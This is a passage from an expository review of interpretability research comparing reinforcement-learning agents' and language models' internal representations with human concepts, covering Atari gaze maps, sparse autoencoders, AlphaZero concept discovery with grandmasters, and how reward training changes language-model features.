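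Other comparisons favour training on reward. Haberland and colleagues cite work on video games in which networks trained on reward predicted brain activity better than networks trained to imitate human players, when the amount and type of data were the same. But Botos and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which networks trained from scratch on a video game did hardly better than untrained ones. *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* (Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues, 2022) compared mice with deep reinforcement learning agents trained on the same task. In both, representations of value and policy became richer with learning, which could happen without the agents and mice sharing any categories of object.

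### Where people and agents look

Eye movements offer a different comparison, which is more about which parts of the screen matter to a player than how the player groups things. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared PPO agents with expert players on six Atari games. The games advanced almost frame by frame for the experts, so the experts had time to look at whatever they needed. The researchers then trained a network to predict where an expert would look, because the agents reached screens that experts rarely see.

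Agents have no eyes to track, so the researchers blurred one small area of the image at a time and measured how much this changed the network. The importance of position (i, j) was

S(i, j) = ½‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

where I is the original image, I′ is the image blurred at that point, and π_u is the activity that feeds the agent's choice of action. This gives a map of the screen, which they correlated with the map of predicted human gaze.

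The average correlation between the agents' maps and predicted human gaze was 0.170 before training and 0.320 after it, so more than half of the final agreement was present before training. Untrained networks already respond to conspicuous things, which people also look at. Maps from agents trained with different random starting points had an average correlation of 0.924, which rules out random variation as the main reason for the gap between agents and people. The human reference was also imperfect, since predicted gaze had a correlation of only 0.562 with where experts looked.

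As the agents improved, their maps became more like the human ones. Across games, the correlation between this similarity and the agents' scores averaged 0.813, compared with 0.404 for similarity to a map of motion on the screen. But, as with AlphaZero's chess concepts, both improved during training, so one may not have caused the other.

The most human-like maps came from agents with a discount factor of 0.9. With a factor of 0.9999, which gives distant rewards almost full weight, the Breakout agent responded mostly to the display of remaining lives, which people rarely look at. Guo and colleagues suggest that people remember such information and check it only occasionally. If so, gaze would understate what people take into account. Agents and people can also have similar maps but use different information, as with the Pong agents whose heat maps highlighted the ball although their play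 depended on the opponent's paddle.

### Where similarity scores go wrong

The choice of items can decide the result. If an experimenter shows only ripe apples and unripe tomatoes, the greengrocer and the agent from the worked example will group them in the same way, and the experimenter will not be able to tell from the data that they use different properties. As with transfer tests, the remedy is to include items that have one property but not the other.

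The result also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose two units respond to a ripe apple with activations (1, 0), to a ripe tomato with (3, 0) and to an unripe apple with (0, 1). The ripe apple is closer to the unripe apple (1.41) than to the ripe tomato (2) in straight-line distance. Cosine similarity, which ignores the strength of a response, is 1 between the ripe apple and the ripe tomato, and 0 between the unripe apple and either of them. The same activations therefore group the fruit by species on the first measure and by ripeness on the second. If two reasonable measures disagree, a researcher should report both.

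Shared causes are harder to deal with. When the ball in Breakout speeds up, the pixels change faster, the player presses more buttons, and an agent's activations change too. Any of these could produce a correlation between agent and brain. One remedy, called variance partitioning, asks what the agent's features add to a simpler explanation:

unique share = R²(agent and pixels) − R²(pixels)

Here R² is the share of variance that a regression predicts in new data. If pixels alone predict 4%, the agent's features alone 5%, and both together 5.5%, the agent's features add only 1.5 percentage points to what pixels predict. Oota and colleagues used this calculation to compare prompts that asked for an action with prompts that asked for reasoning. For the vision-language model, activations from the two kinds of prompt shared 78% of the variance they predicted. For the action model, the reasoning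 prompt's unique share was −8%, which can happen when extra predictors make a regression worse on new data.

In their regressions, Botos and colleagues controlled for button presses, the game and level, and the passage of time. They also shuffled the models' activations within an episode, which lowered the scores considerably. Shuffling would not have had this effect if the models had predicted only which game someone was playing.

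Reporting choices can inflate a score. Oota and colleagues tested every layer and reported the best one. They acknowledge that this makes their scores slightly optimistic, because they chose the layer using the same held-out data that they scored it on. Their average for the prompted vision-language model also rises from 0.047 to 0.148 when poorly predicted voxels are excluded. Two studies that report "the correlation with the brain" may therefore have measured quite different things.

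A more basic problem is that most of these scores give no special weight to the categories in question. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) propose a measure that does in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they find the direction in each system's activity that best separates the two. They then check whether the same images are clear or borderline examples of their category in both systems. Two systems could both be 90% accurate without any match in which images are borderline.

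Noise lowers such a correlation, so Qian and colleagues split each system's units or neurons into two halves and calculate

corrected correlation = r_cross / r_self

where r_cross is the average agreement between halves of different systems and r_self the average agreement between halves of the same one. If r_cross is 0.3 and r_self is 0.6, the corrected value is 0.5.

On 3,200 pictures of objects in eight classes, agreement was 0.57 between two macaques and averaged 0.29 between the macaques and 43 image classifiers. More accurate classifiers agreed with the monkeys less. The classifiers could tell the categories apart, but different pictures were hard for them than for the monkeys. Using this measure on a game-playing agent would require screens with human labels and a check that a weighted sum of the agent's activations can separate the categories.

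### From a brain correlation to a category

Suppose a unit in a Breakout agent tracks the ball's horizontal position, and a voxel in a player's parietal cortex tracks where the player is about to move. Their activity will be correlated, so an encoding model that predicts the voxel's activity from the unit's will score well. But the unit might respond to any small bright moving patch, while the player knows that it is a ball and will recognise another one in the next game. The score is good evidence that the agent and the player's brain both carry information about position, but it doesn't show which objects either would treat as the same kind of thing.

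As with a probe, a low score is weak evidence that the agent lacks a category. The scanner may not detect the brain's signal for that category, or the voxels may come from a region that has little to do with it. Higher visual areas are better than motor cortex for studying object categories, but even there a correlation can come from shape or texture rather than category.

To test for a category, an experiment has to change the category while keeping everything else the same, as Freedman's team did when it retrained a monkey to sort the same cat-dog blends in a new way. An experimenter could show people and agents the same pictures of the four fruits, rewarding half of each group for sorting by ripeness and the other half for sorting by species. If reward shapes categories similarly in both, agents trained on ripeness should predict brain activity better in people trained on ripeness than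 in people trained on species. The pictures and the architecture would be the same in every comparison, so neither could explain the difference. The experimenter would also have to keep changing which button goes with which answer, because otherwise the regression might succeed just by predicting finger movements.

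## Finding features that have no human name

Similarity scores can't show what an agent's features respond to, and probes can do so only for concepts that somebody thought to test. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as "alien", which may be right, but the low scores show only that these particular concepts are hard to read there. Finding out what the deeper layers represent instead requires looking for patterns in the activations without deciding in advance what they mean.

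### Clustering and factorisation

Clustering sorts an agent's states into groups with similar activations. It assumes that each state belongs to exactly one group, and the experimenter usually has to choose how many groups there are. Non-negative matrix factorisation, the method behind the CoinRun agent's coin and buzzsaw features, instead describes each state as a mixture of patterns. If the rows of a table Z hold the activations for different states, it looks for two smaller tables such that

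Z ≈ WH, with no negative entries in W or H

Each row of H is a pattern of activations, and each row of W gives the amount of each pattern in one state. A CoinRun screen with a coin and a buzzsaw can contain a pattern for each, whereas clustering would put the screen in a single group. The method assumes that patterns only add together, so it poorly suits features that work by lowering other activations. If the experimenter allows too few patterns, unrelated features may end up in the same one.

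McGrath and colleagues also factorised AlphaZero's activations and found several factors that people could interpret. The search needed no labels, but someone still had to look at each factor and decide what it represented.

That last step can go wrong even when everyone agrees on the name. Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, trained PPO agents on four Procgen games with an added clustering module. The module maps each screen's activations to a point on a plane, keeps similar screens close together, and assigns each point to the nearest of eight centres. In the game Ninja, the agent jumps along ledges to reach a mushroom at the right-hand end. The groups looked like skills, such as preparing to jump to a higher ledge, or moving to the right edge and touching the mushroom.

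Fifteen people each watched grouped clips from two of three games. They rated whether the clips in a group showed the same skill and whether they matched a written description. The average ratings for each game were between 4.10 and 4.36 out of 5.

However, in one Ninja episode, the agent's activations stayed in the "mushroom" group while it went back and forth on a ledge for a long time with no mushroom visible. The group seems to have depended on the wall at the right-hand end. In Jumper, the agent looks for a carrot using a radar display. When Zhang and colleagues erased the carrot from a screen in the group they had described as "touching the carrot below", the screen stayed in that group, so the radar was enough to keep it there. The raters presumably accepted the descriptions because the carrot and the radar nearly always match.

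The study doesn't show whether ordinary agents have such groups. The module trained together with the agent and made the groups tighter, while a plot of an ordinary PPO agent's activations showed no clear clusters. The raters also weren't shown clips grouped at random or by an untrained network for comparison. Successive screens look alike, so even a poor grouping could produce clips that each seem to show one action. However, the screens within a group were less alike in their pixels with trained weights than with untrained ones (in Ninja, the average distance from the group's mean image rose from 87.6 to 141.5), which suggests that the trained groups depend on more than overall appearance.

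### Sparse autoencoders

A layer may represent more features than it has units, an arrangement called superposition. For example, the activations of a layer with two units can be drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet, and three features (coin, saw and enemy) can have arrows 120 degrees apart. If only a coin is present, the activations point in the coin direction and later layers can detect the coin. If all three are present with equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty screen. Superposition therefore works only if the features are rarely active together.

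A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, then uses z to reconstruct h. Training minimises

‖ĥ − h‖² + β Σ|z_j|

where ĥ is the reconstruction and β sets the penalty for using many features at once. Another version has no penalty and simply keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero. Each entry of z is then a candidate feature, and the experimenter works out what it responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

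The method assumes that features are directions whose contributions add up, that few are active at once, and that the experimenter has guessed that number well. These assumptions can fail, at least in language models, where most of the research has been done. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that an autoencoder with the wrong number of active features fails to separate the model's underlying features. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) attributes part of what autoencoders fail to reconstruct to nonlinear error. A feature in the unreconstructed remainder could go unnoticed. *Position* (2025) calls on researchers to measure routinely how consistent the learned features are. This matters especially for a feature without a human name, because one that disappears when the autoencoder is retrained may have come from the autoencoder rather than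 the agent.

Few researchers have tried the method on agents trained from scratch by reward. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) trained 24 DQNs on the Atari game Ms. Pacman for 20,000 games each. Their average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411. DuPlessie then fitted a separate autoencoder to each network, which expanded a layer of 512 units into 2,048 features and allowed 50 of them to be active at a time.

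Between 70% and 85% of the features never became active in 2,500 games. Since 50 features have to be active on every frame, these "dead" features force the others to be active more often. If 80% are dead, about 410 remain, and each is active on 12% of frames on average. DuPlessie considers features active on more than about 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable. Many live features were well below this, and most of those that looked promising by this measure were interpretable, although a large minority were not. DuPlessie judged interpretability by watching the features, without blind raters or a prediction test.

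One of the clearer features was most active when the player was leaving the bottom-right corner after picking up a power-up. It discouraged moves down or right, where the agent had already collected many of the points. Another feature was active mostly when the player was heading for the power-up in the top-right corner, and it then encouraged moves up and to the right. Its other activations came when an edible ghost was nearby in the upper right, and it then encouraged moving right and discouraged turning left.

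DuPlessie counts the second feature as a failure of the autoencoder, which had plenty of unused features that could have separated the two situations. But the two may be a single category for the agent. Points lie to the right in both, and a DQN may well represent states alike if their action values are similar. People would see two situations because they would describe what is on the screen. To tell these explanations apart, one could compare the network's action values in the two situations and check whether new autoencoders also combine them.

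The networks that scored best tended to have autoencoders with a moderate number of live features, and a curve fitted to this number accounted for 33% of the variation in score. DuPlessie suggests that the number may reflect how many features the game requires, but it may also have a cause unrelated to the game. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* traces dead features in many networks to a few dimensions with large values on every input, which lock most of the autoencoder's features into inactivity before training starts. Checking the Ms. Pacman networks for such dimensions would show whether this explains their dead features.

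A simpler task makes it easier to check what an autoencoder finds. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which an agent sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. Every shape belongs in a different bucket under each rule, so the result of the first move reveals which rule applies. The agent was a small transformer that first imitated scripted moves and then trained on reward.

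One feature was active at the beginning of episodes, when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. These moves succeeded about half the time, as expected if the agent was guessing between two rules. An experimenter who had listed only shapes and buckets would not have thought to look for a feature like this. But Tan and colleagues don't report editing the feature, so we don't know whether the agent uses it. They also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores, not just its activations, which makes features tied to particular moves more likely.

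Their figures show how a search can make a set of features look like a better detector than it is. For each bucket, they selected all the features that were right at least 80% of the time when active. At least one of these was active in every decision that involved the bucket. But because the features made different mistakes, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51% of the time on average when at least one of them was active.

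### Searching AlphaZero for concepts that people lack

AlphaZero plays at a superhuman level, so it is a natural place to look for useful concepts that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for them in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The figures here come from the 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

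They assumed, as linear probes do, that a concept is a direction v in a layer's activations. A probe needs labels to find the direction. In their method, AlphaZero's own search replaces the labels. From a given position it explores many lines of play, meaning sequences of moves and replies, and prefers one. The researchers compared the chosen line with a rejected one and solved

minimise Σ|v_i| such that v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ at every step t

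where z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activations t moves into the chosen and the rejected line. As in the chess probes, the penalty favours a v with few non-zero entries. A vector of nothing but zeros would satisfy these inequalities at no cost, so any usable version has to require a difference above zero.

Suppose a layer has two units. The chosen line produces activations (3, 1) and then (4, 1), the rejected line produces (1, 1) and then (1, 2), and we require the chosen line to score at least 1 higher at each step. The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0), in which the second unit has no weight. The chosen line then scores 1.5 against 0.5 at the first step and 2 against 0.5 at the second. Whatever the first unit responds to may be the reason AlphaZero preferred the chosen line.

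AlphaZero may also choose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, in which case the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branched off later, which leaves fewer directions that fit by accident. To find advanced ideas, they used positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of it preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker.

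### What the ranks show

To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues fed AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from grandmasters' games. They calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, out of a possible 16,384. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The ranks of the inputs were nearly equal (728 and 730), so the higher ranks for AlphaZero's games don't simply come from a greater variety of positions.

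If every activation pattern from AlphaZero's games were a combination of patterns from the human games, the AlphaZero patterns could not have a higher rank than the human ones. At least 412 directions in layer 19 must therefore occur in the AlphaZero sample but not in the human one. But a direction need not be a concept, and a direction that decides games and one along which the activations hardly vary count equally towards rank. Two samples of human games would probably also each contain some directions that the other lacks, so comparing them would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

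The "human" activations are also AlphaZero's responses to positions that people reached, so they contain no direct information about how the players thought. A grandmaster may understand an idea well but rarely get to use it because opponents avoid it.

### Two filters

The search produced many candidates, some of which represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The first filter kept concepts that another network could learn. For each candidate, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where the same vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

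For comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less. But the students that trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so the prototypes may have helped partly because they are good training material in general, not only because they are examples of one idea. The student was also an earlier version of its teacher, with the same architecture, which is an advantage a person doesn't have.

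The second filter tested novelty. The researchers took a number of basis directions from the human games and as many from AlphaZero's, and calculated

novelty = (error when rebuilding v from human directions) − (error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero's directions)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 survived the first filter and 17 or 18 survived both. The novelty filter somewhat favours accepting candidates, because they came from positions in AlphaZero's games. A stricter filter would test the candidates against games not used to find them.

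### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1 they looked for the best move. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. In phase 3 they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

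| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which Schut and colleagues call statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because with these results it can't be below about 0.32 if calculated across the concepts. A sign test on the ten concepts that changed gives weaker support still, since chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to two about 11% of the time.

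The researchers assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random, which guards against a systematic difference in difficulty. They had used a control for the student network but had no similar control for the players. No grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions or took the final test without studying. The players may therefore have learned to look for stranger moves rather than the concepts themselves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players, who routinely look for unobvious ideas. They describe the study as a proof of concept. An easy way to separate the two explanations would be to add puzzles to phase 3 from concepts that a player had not studied, since a general taste for strange moves should help with those puzzles too.

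The players' comments were mostly admiring. They called ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". They found the puzzles "very complicated", and even after seeing a solution, one player called it a nice idea that is hard to spot.

### New categories or familiar ideas in new places

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to threaten a knight, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn near the king, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Some moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and continues to develop the other pieces. The sacrifice leaves White better only because the pawn's advance slightly weakened Black's position, and it would lose otherwise.

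Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move. In one continuation, White then offers the pawn in front of its king. The grandmaster missed both ideas. Overall, the grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

Chess players have long provoked weaknesses and sacrificed queens. Schut and colleagues say the strategies are known individually and the novelty lies in combining them in these positions. They also admit that it is not clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. When they linked the concept to known ones in a graph, it had positive connections to gaining space and recapturing material, which would fit many plans in chess.

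A combination of familiar ideas can still be a new category. A passed pawn, for example, combines a pawn with the absence of certain enemy pawns. It is a concept because players can tell which pawns are passed and play accordingly. The grandmaster study tested only how players played, not whether they could tell which positions belonged to a concept. To test that, one could mix new positions from two of AlphaZero's concepts and ask trained players to separate them. If they could, they would have learned a new category, even if nobody could define it. If they found better moves but couldn't separate the positions, they would more likely have learned when familiar ideas work. At present, this second explanation fits the evidence better, because it accounts for the improvement and the comments without assuming that each vector stands for a single idea.

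### Coining words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples because the researchers had no words for what AlphaZero was doing. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose creating new words. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and want words for both the human concepts we wish to teach machines and the machine concepts we need to learn. A good word should be general enough to use in many contexts and specific enough to be informative.

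They tried the idea on a language model. One new word let them control the length of its answers, and another made its answers more varied. These tests show that a new word can help people steer a model, but they don't show whether a person can learn a machine's concept through a new word, because length and variety are human concepts that already have names.

Reward-trained agents are well suited to testing whether invented names help people understand features. The "touching the carrot" group in Jumper would have been less misleading under an invented name, because nobody would have assumed that it depended on carrots. For one of AlphaZero's concepts, some players could learn an invented word from 20 positions that fit the concept and 20 that don't, while other players studied the same positions without the word. If the word helped, the players who learned it should classify new positions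 more accurately, and two players who learned it separately should agree on where it applies. Without that agreement, people might use the same word for different things and not notice.

### Features people could learn and features they couldn't

Some features lack a name only because nobody had a reason to invent one. The high-low frequency detector was an example until Olah and colleagues named it, since people can see the contrast it responds to as soon as someone points it out. Other features take work to learn. AlphaZero's concepts are an example if the grandmasters' improvement did not come only from a greater willingness to choose unusual moves. Learning these concepts took expert players, many examples and hard thought, and even then the players solved fewer than half of the new puzzles.

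It is much harder to show that people can't learn a feature. The grandmasters made no progress on three concepts and did worse on two, but this is hardly evidence that people can't learn them, because each concept had only one student, who was tested on about four puzzles before and after. An experimenter would first have to show that there is something to learn. The feature should reappear when the experimenter repeats the search, and changing it should alter the agent's behaviour predictably. Another network should also be able to learn it from the same examples that people receive, because otherwise the examples may be inadequate.

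The people would then need plenty of time, feedback on every answer and more than one style of teaching. They should also learn a comparison feature of similar complexity, so that boredom or poor teaching can't explain a failure. If they still sorted new cases no better than chance, while the network sorted them well, that would be good evidence that people can't learn the feature by these methods, though a better teacher might still succeed.

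Even then, people might be unable to learn a feature for different reasons. Suppose a feature is active whenever a weighted sum of 200 pixels exceeds some threshold. Anyone can understand this rule and apply it with a calculator, but probably nobody could apply it by eye during a game. An experimenter could remove the need to calculate by displaying the sum on the screen. If people could then sort new cases correctly and predict what the agent would do, the obstacle was calculation. If they could sort the cases but not predict the agent's actions, they would be able to tell when the feature is active without knowing what part it plays in the agent's choices.

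## Applying the tests to language models trained by reward

Most of the game-playing agents described so far started with random weights, so their features had to come from the game and its reward. Many of today's agents are language models, which learn to predict human text before they receive any reward. That text mentions apples, tomatoes and greengrocers many times, so finding a human concept in such an agent is little evidence about what the model learned from reward. It is more useful to compare the same model before and after reward training. The training might preserve the concepts that the model learned from human text, change how the model uses them, or replace them.

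For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. In a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores each one. The method then makes answer i more or less probable according to

A_i = R_i − mean(R)

where R_i is the answer's reward. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1, the mean is 0.25, so the correct answers get 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every A_i is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. On any one question, then, training can only strengthen something the model already does now and then. This is a reason to expect reward to leave most existing concepts alone.

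### Object concepts as a starting point

In a standard test of similarity structure, the subject picks the odd one out of three objects. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects from language models. The models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, according to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026). The judgements fitted a space of 66 dimensions, many of which people could name, such as "animal-related", and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgements. But ChatGPT-3.5 had already been trained by reward based on human ratings, so this result can't show how much of that structure came from text alone.

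The match is also incomplete. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used LLaMA3-70B's representations to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The model's accuracy stayed below 67.67%, the ceiling set by how much people agree with one another. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models fell short on features tied to the senses and movement.

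In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) examined what makes the match between models and humans better or worse. They collected 35,000 similarity judgements about 128 objects from each of 77 models, turned each model's judgements into a map of the objects, and rotated and scaled the map to fit the human one. Training to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a good fit. For the few model families with checkpoints from several stages, the fit improved after training on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. Training with reward for verifiably correct answers had a "more muted" effect.

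That suggests reward training changes object concepts little, although the number of checkpoints is small. The benefit of instruction training is harder to interpret, because the researchers used the models' answers and not their activations. A model without this training may group objects as people do but answer the question poorly. The fit correlated with scores on a test of instruction following (0.68), which is consistent with this explanation.

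### How few weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after training. Reward training and related methods left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights stayed the same after more than 8,000 steps of reward training, which came directly after the model learned from text.

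"Unchanged" here means a difference of at most 0.00001, so some of these weights may have moved slightly. The changes were also spread over nearly every layer. Changing a small share of the weights can still have a large effect, as when a weight edit made the CoinRun agent partly blind to buzzsaws, so we can't infer from this count how many concepts changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small changes mainly to the training data. In reward training, a model usually learns from text it has just written, which it was already likely to produce. Imitating answers from another source requires larger changes. They found that the changes were also sparse when a model imitated its own best answers, so the source of the text may matter more than the reward.

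### Features before and after training

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies of the same model on the same mathematical data, one by imitation and one by reward. They then compared each copy with the original using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate output direction d for each model, and the researchers calculated

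share = ‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_original‖ + ‖d_trained‖)

where ‖d‖ is the size of the direction. A feature that both models use equally scores 0.5, and one found only in the trained model scores 1. Most features were close to 0.5. Imitation produced many features above 0.8 and also left many that only the original model had. Reward produced few of either.

However, the number of "new" features depends on the tool used to find them. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), some types of crosscoder never found a feature exclusive to one input in any pair of inputs. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports one feature, exclusive to a reward-trained model, that was enough to steer its use of software tools. But its crosscoder reserves some features for each model, so it has exclusive features by design. Shi and colleagues used the same tool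 for imitation and reward, so the contrast they found between the two is more reliable than either count alone.

They also searched for features behind the model's improvement on subjects other than mathematics. For each subject, they took questions that only the reward-trained model got right and looked for features that were more active in it than in the original. For one model, Qwen3-4B, 50 features met this condition on all five tests. On one test of elementary science, setting these features to zero made the reward-trained model fail 46.2% of these questions, and raising the features in the original model made it answer 36.3% correctly.

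These figures are weaker than they look because the researchers chose questions that the original model had failed, so any change to its answers could only help. A model that started guessing at random among the four options would get 25% right. Qwen3-4B's gains on the five tests ranged from 21.2% to 38.0%. The larger Qwen2.5-7B gained 55.6% on one test, which guessing can't explain, but only 12.5% on another. Raising 50 random features by the same amount would show how much of the gain comes from disrupting the model.

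In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked features during training. They fitted a single sparse autoencoder to activations from 13 checkpoints of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed much over 600 training steps. Those that became more active responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step in the solution. Some that became less active responded to the things and units in the problem.

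The reward required a correct answer inside a particular marker. In one problem about DVDs, the original model worked out the right answer, 7, but left out the marker and earned nothing. The researchers therefore scored answers both with and without this requirement:

| Model | Correct and marked | Correct in any form |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Original with the strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% |
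| After reward training | 17.5% | 30.8% |

Most of the early gain was therefore in how the model presented its answers. Another 2,000 training steps did improve the mathematics, raising the share of answers that were correct in any form from 30.0% to 40.8%. In a related model, the researchers found 29 problems that it solved only after reward training. The original model solved each at least once in 64 attempts, as one would expect if training mostly strengthens answers the model can already produce.

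This is good evidence that training with reward changed little among the features the autoencoder could describe. But the autoencoder failed to account for 52% to 54% of the variation in the activations, so the training could have produced a new concept that the autoencoder missed.

A similar search shows that a reward-related feature can turn out to be a proxy. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) looked for features that separate high-reward from low-reward reasoning. Some separated the two well, but they mostly responded to whether the solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of high-reward solutions and 69% of low-reward ones.

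### New abilities or better timing

Reward could leave a model's features alone and still change when it uses them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by trying to rebuild a reasoning model from the base model it came from. The method has three steps:

1. A very small sparse autoencoder sorts the sentences in the reasoning model's writing into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or going back to try something else.
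2. For each category, the researchers find a direction that makes the base model write more like the reasoning model when they add it to the base model's activations.
3. The base model then solves new problems. Where the two models would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which direction to add.

The result is a hybrid in which the base model does the writing and the reasoning model supplies the timing. Its score is

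recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Across three sets of mathematics problems, recovery averaged about 76% for four models trained by reward and 11% for four trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Three of the nine pairs used the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them the easiest to compare. On one set of 500 problems, their results were:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Recovery |
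|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reward | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then reward | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

The controls support the claim that timing matters. For two of the reward-trained models, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% when the researchers chose the category at random, and below zero when they replaced the directions with random ones. The reasoning model still helps the hybrid throughout, but for the reward-trained pairs the researchers changed only about 5% to 12% of tokens, which gave them little opportunity to dictate the answer.

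The title claims somewhat more than the results support. The two larger reward-trained models recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap on the harder problems, so up to half of what they learned from reward could be something other than timing. Low recovery after imitation could also mean the method failed to find the right directions, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. QwQ was also trained by reward, but its recovery was similar to the imitation model's. Developers often train models by imitation first and reward afterwards, so the result for reward alone may not describe those models.

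Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, give a clear example of training giving an existing feature a new use. They found a direction in a base model's activations that made a reasoning model go back and reconsider when added to its activations, but did not have this effect in the base model. The reasoning model had learned by imitation, so this isn't evidence about training by reward, but it shows that a direction can exist before training and affect behaviour only afterwards.

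### Hypotheses from Diplomacy games

Diplomacy is closer to the games in earlier sections than mathematics is, since mathematics has a right answer and a fairly fixed way of writing it down. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and they negotiate, form alliances and break them. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,400 game records from two training runs of a large language model, Qwen3-235B, only one of which improved.

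The researchers gave the agent's transcripts to another language model, from Google's Gemma family, and recorded the activations of features in a sparse autoencoder fitted to that model. The features therefore describe the agent's writing as Gemma represents it, rather than the agent's internal workings. The researchers calculated whether each feature became more or less common during the agent's training. A language model then described the features and grouped similar ones into hypotheses, such as that the agent increasingly wrote as Napoleon, using royal titles.

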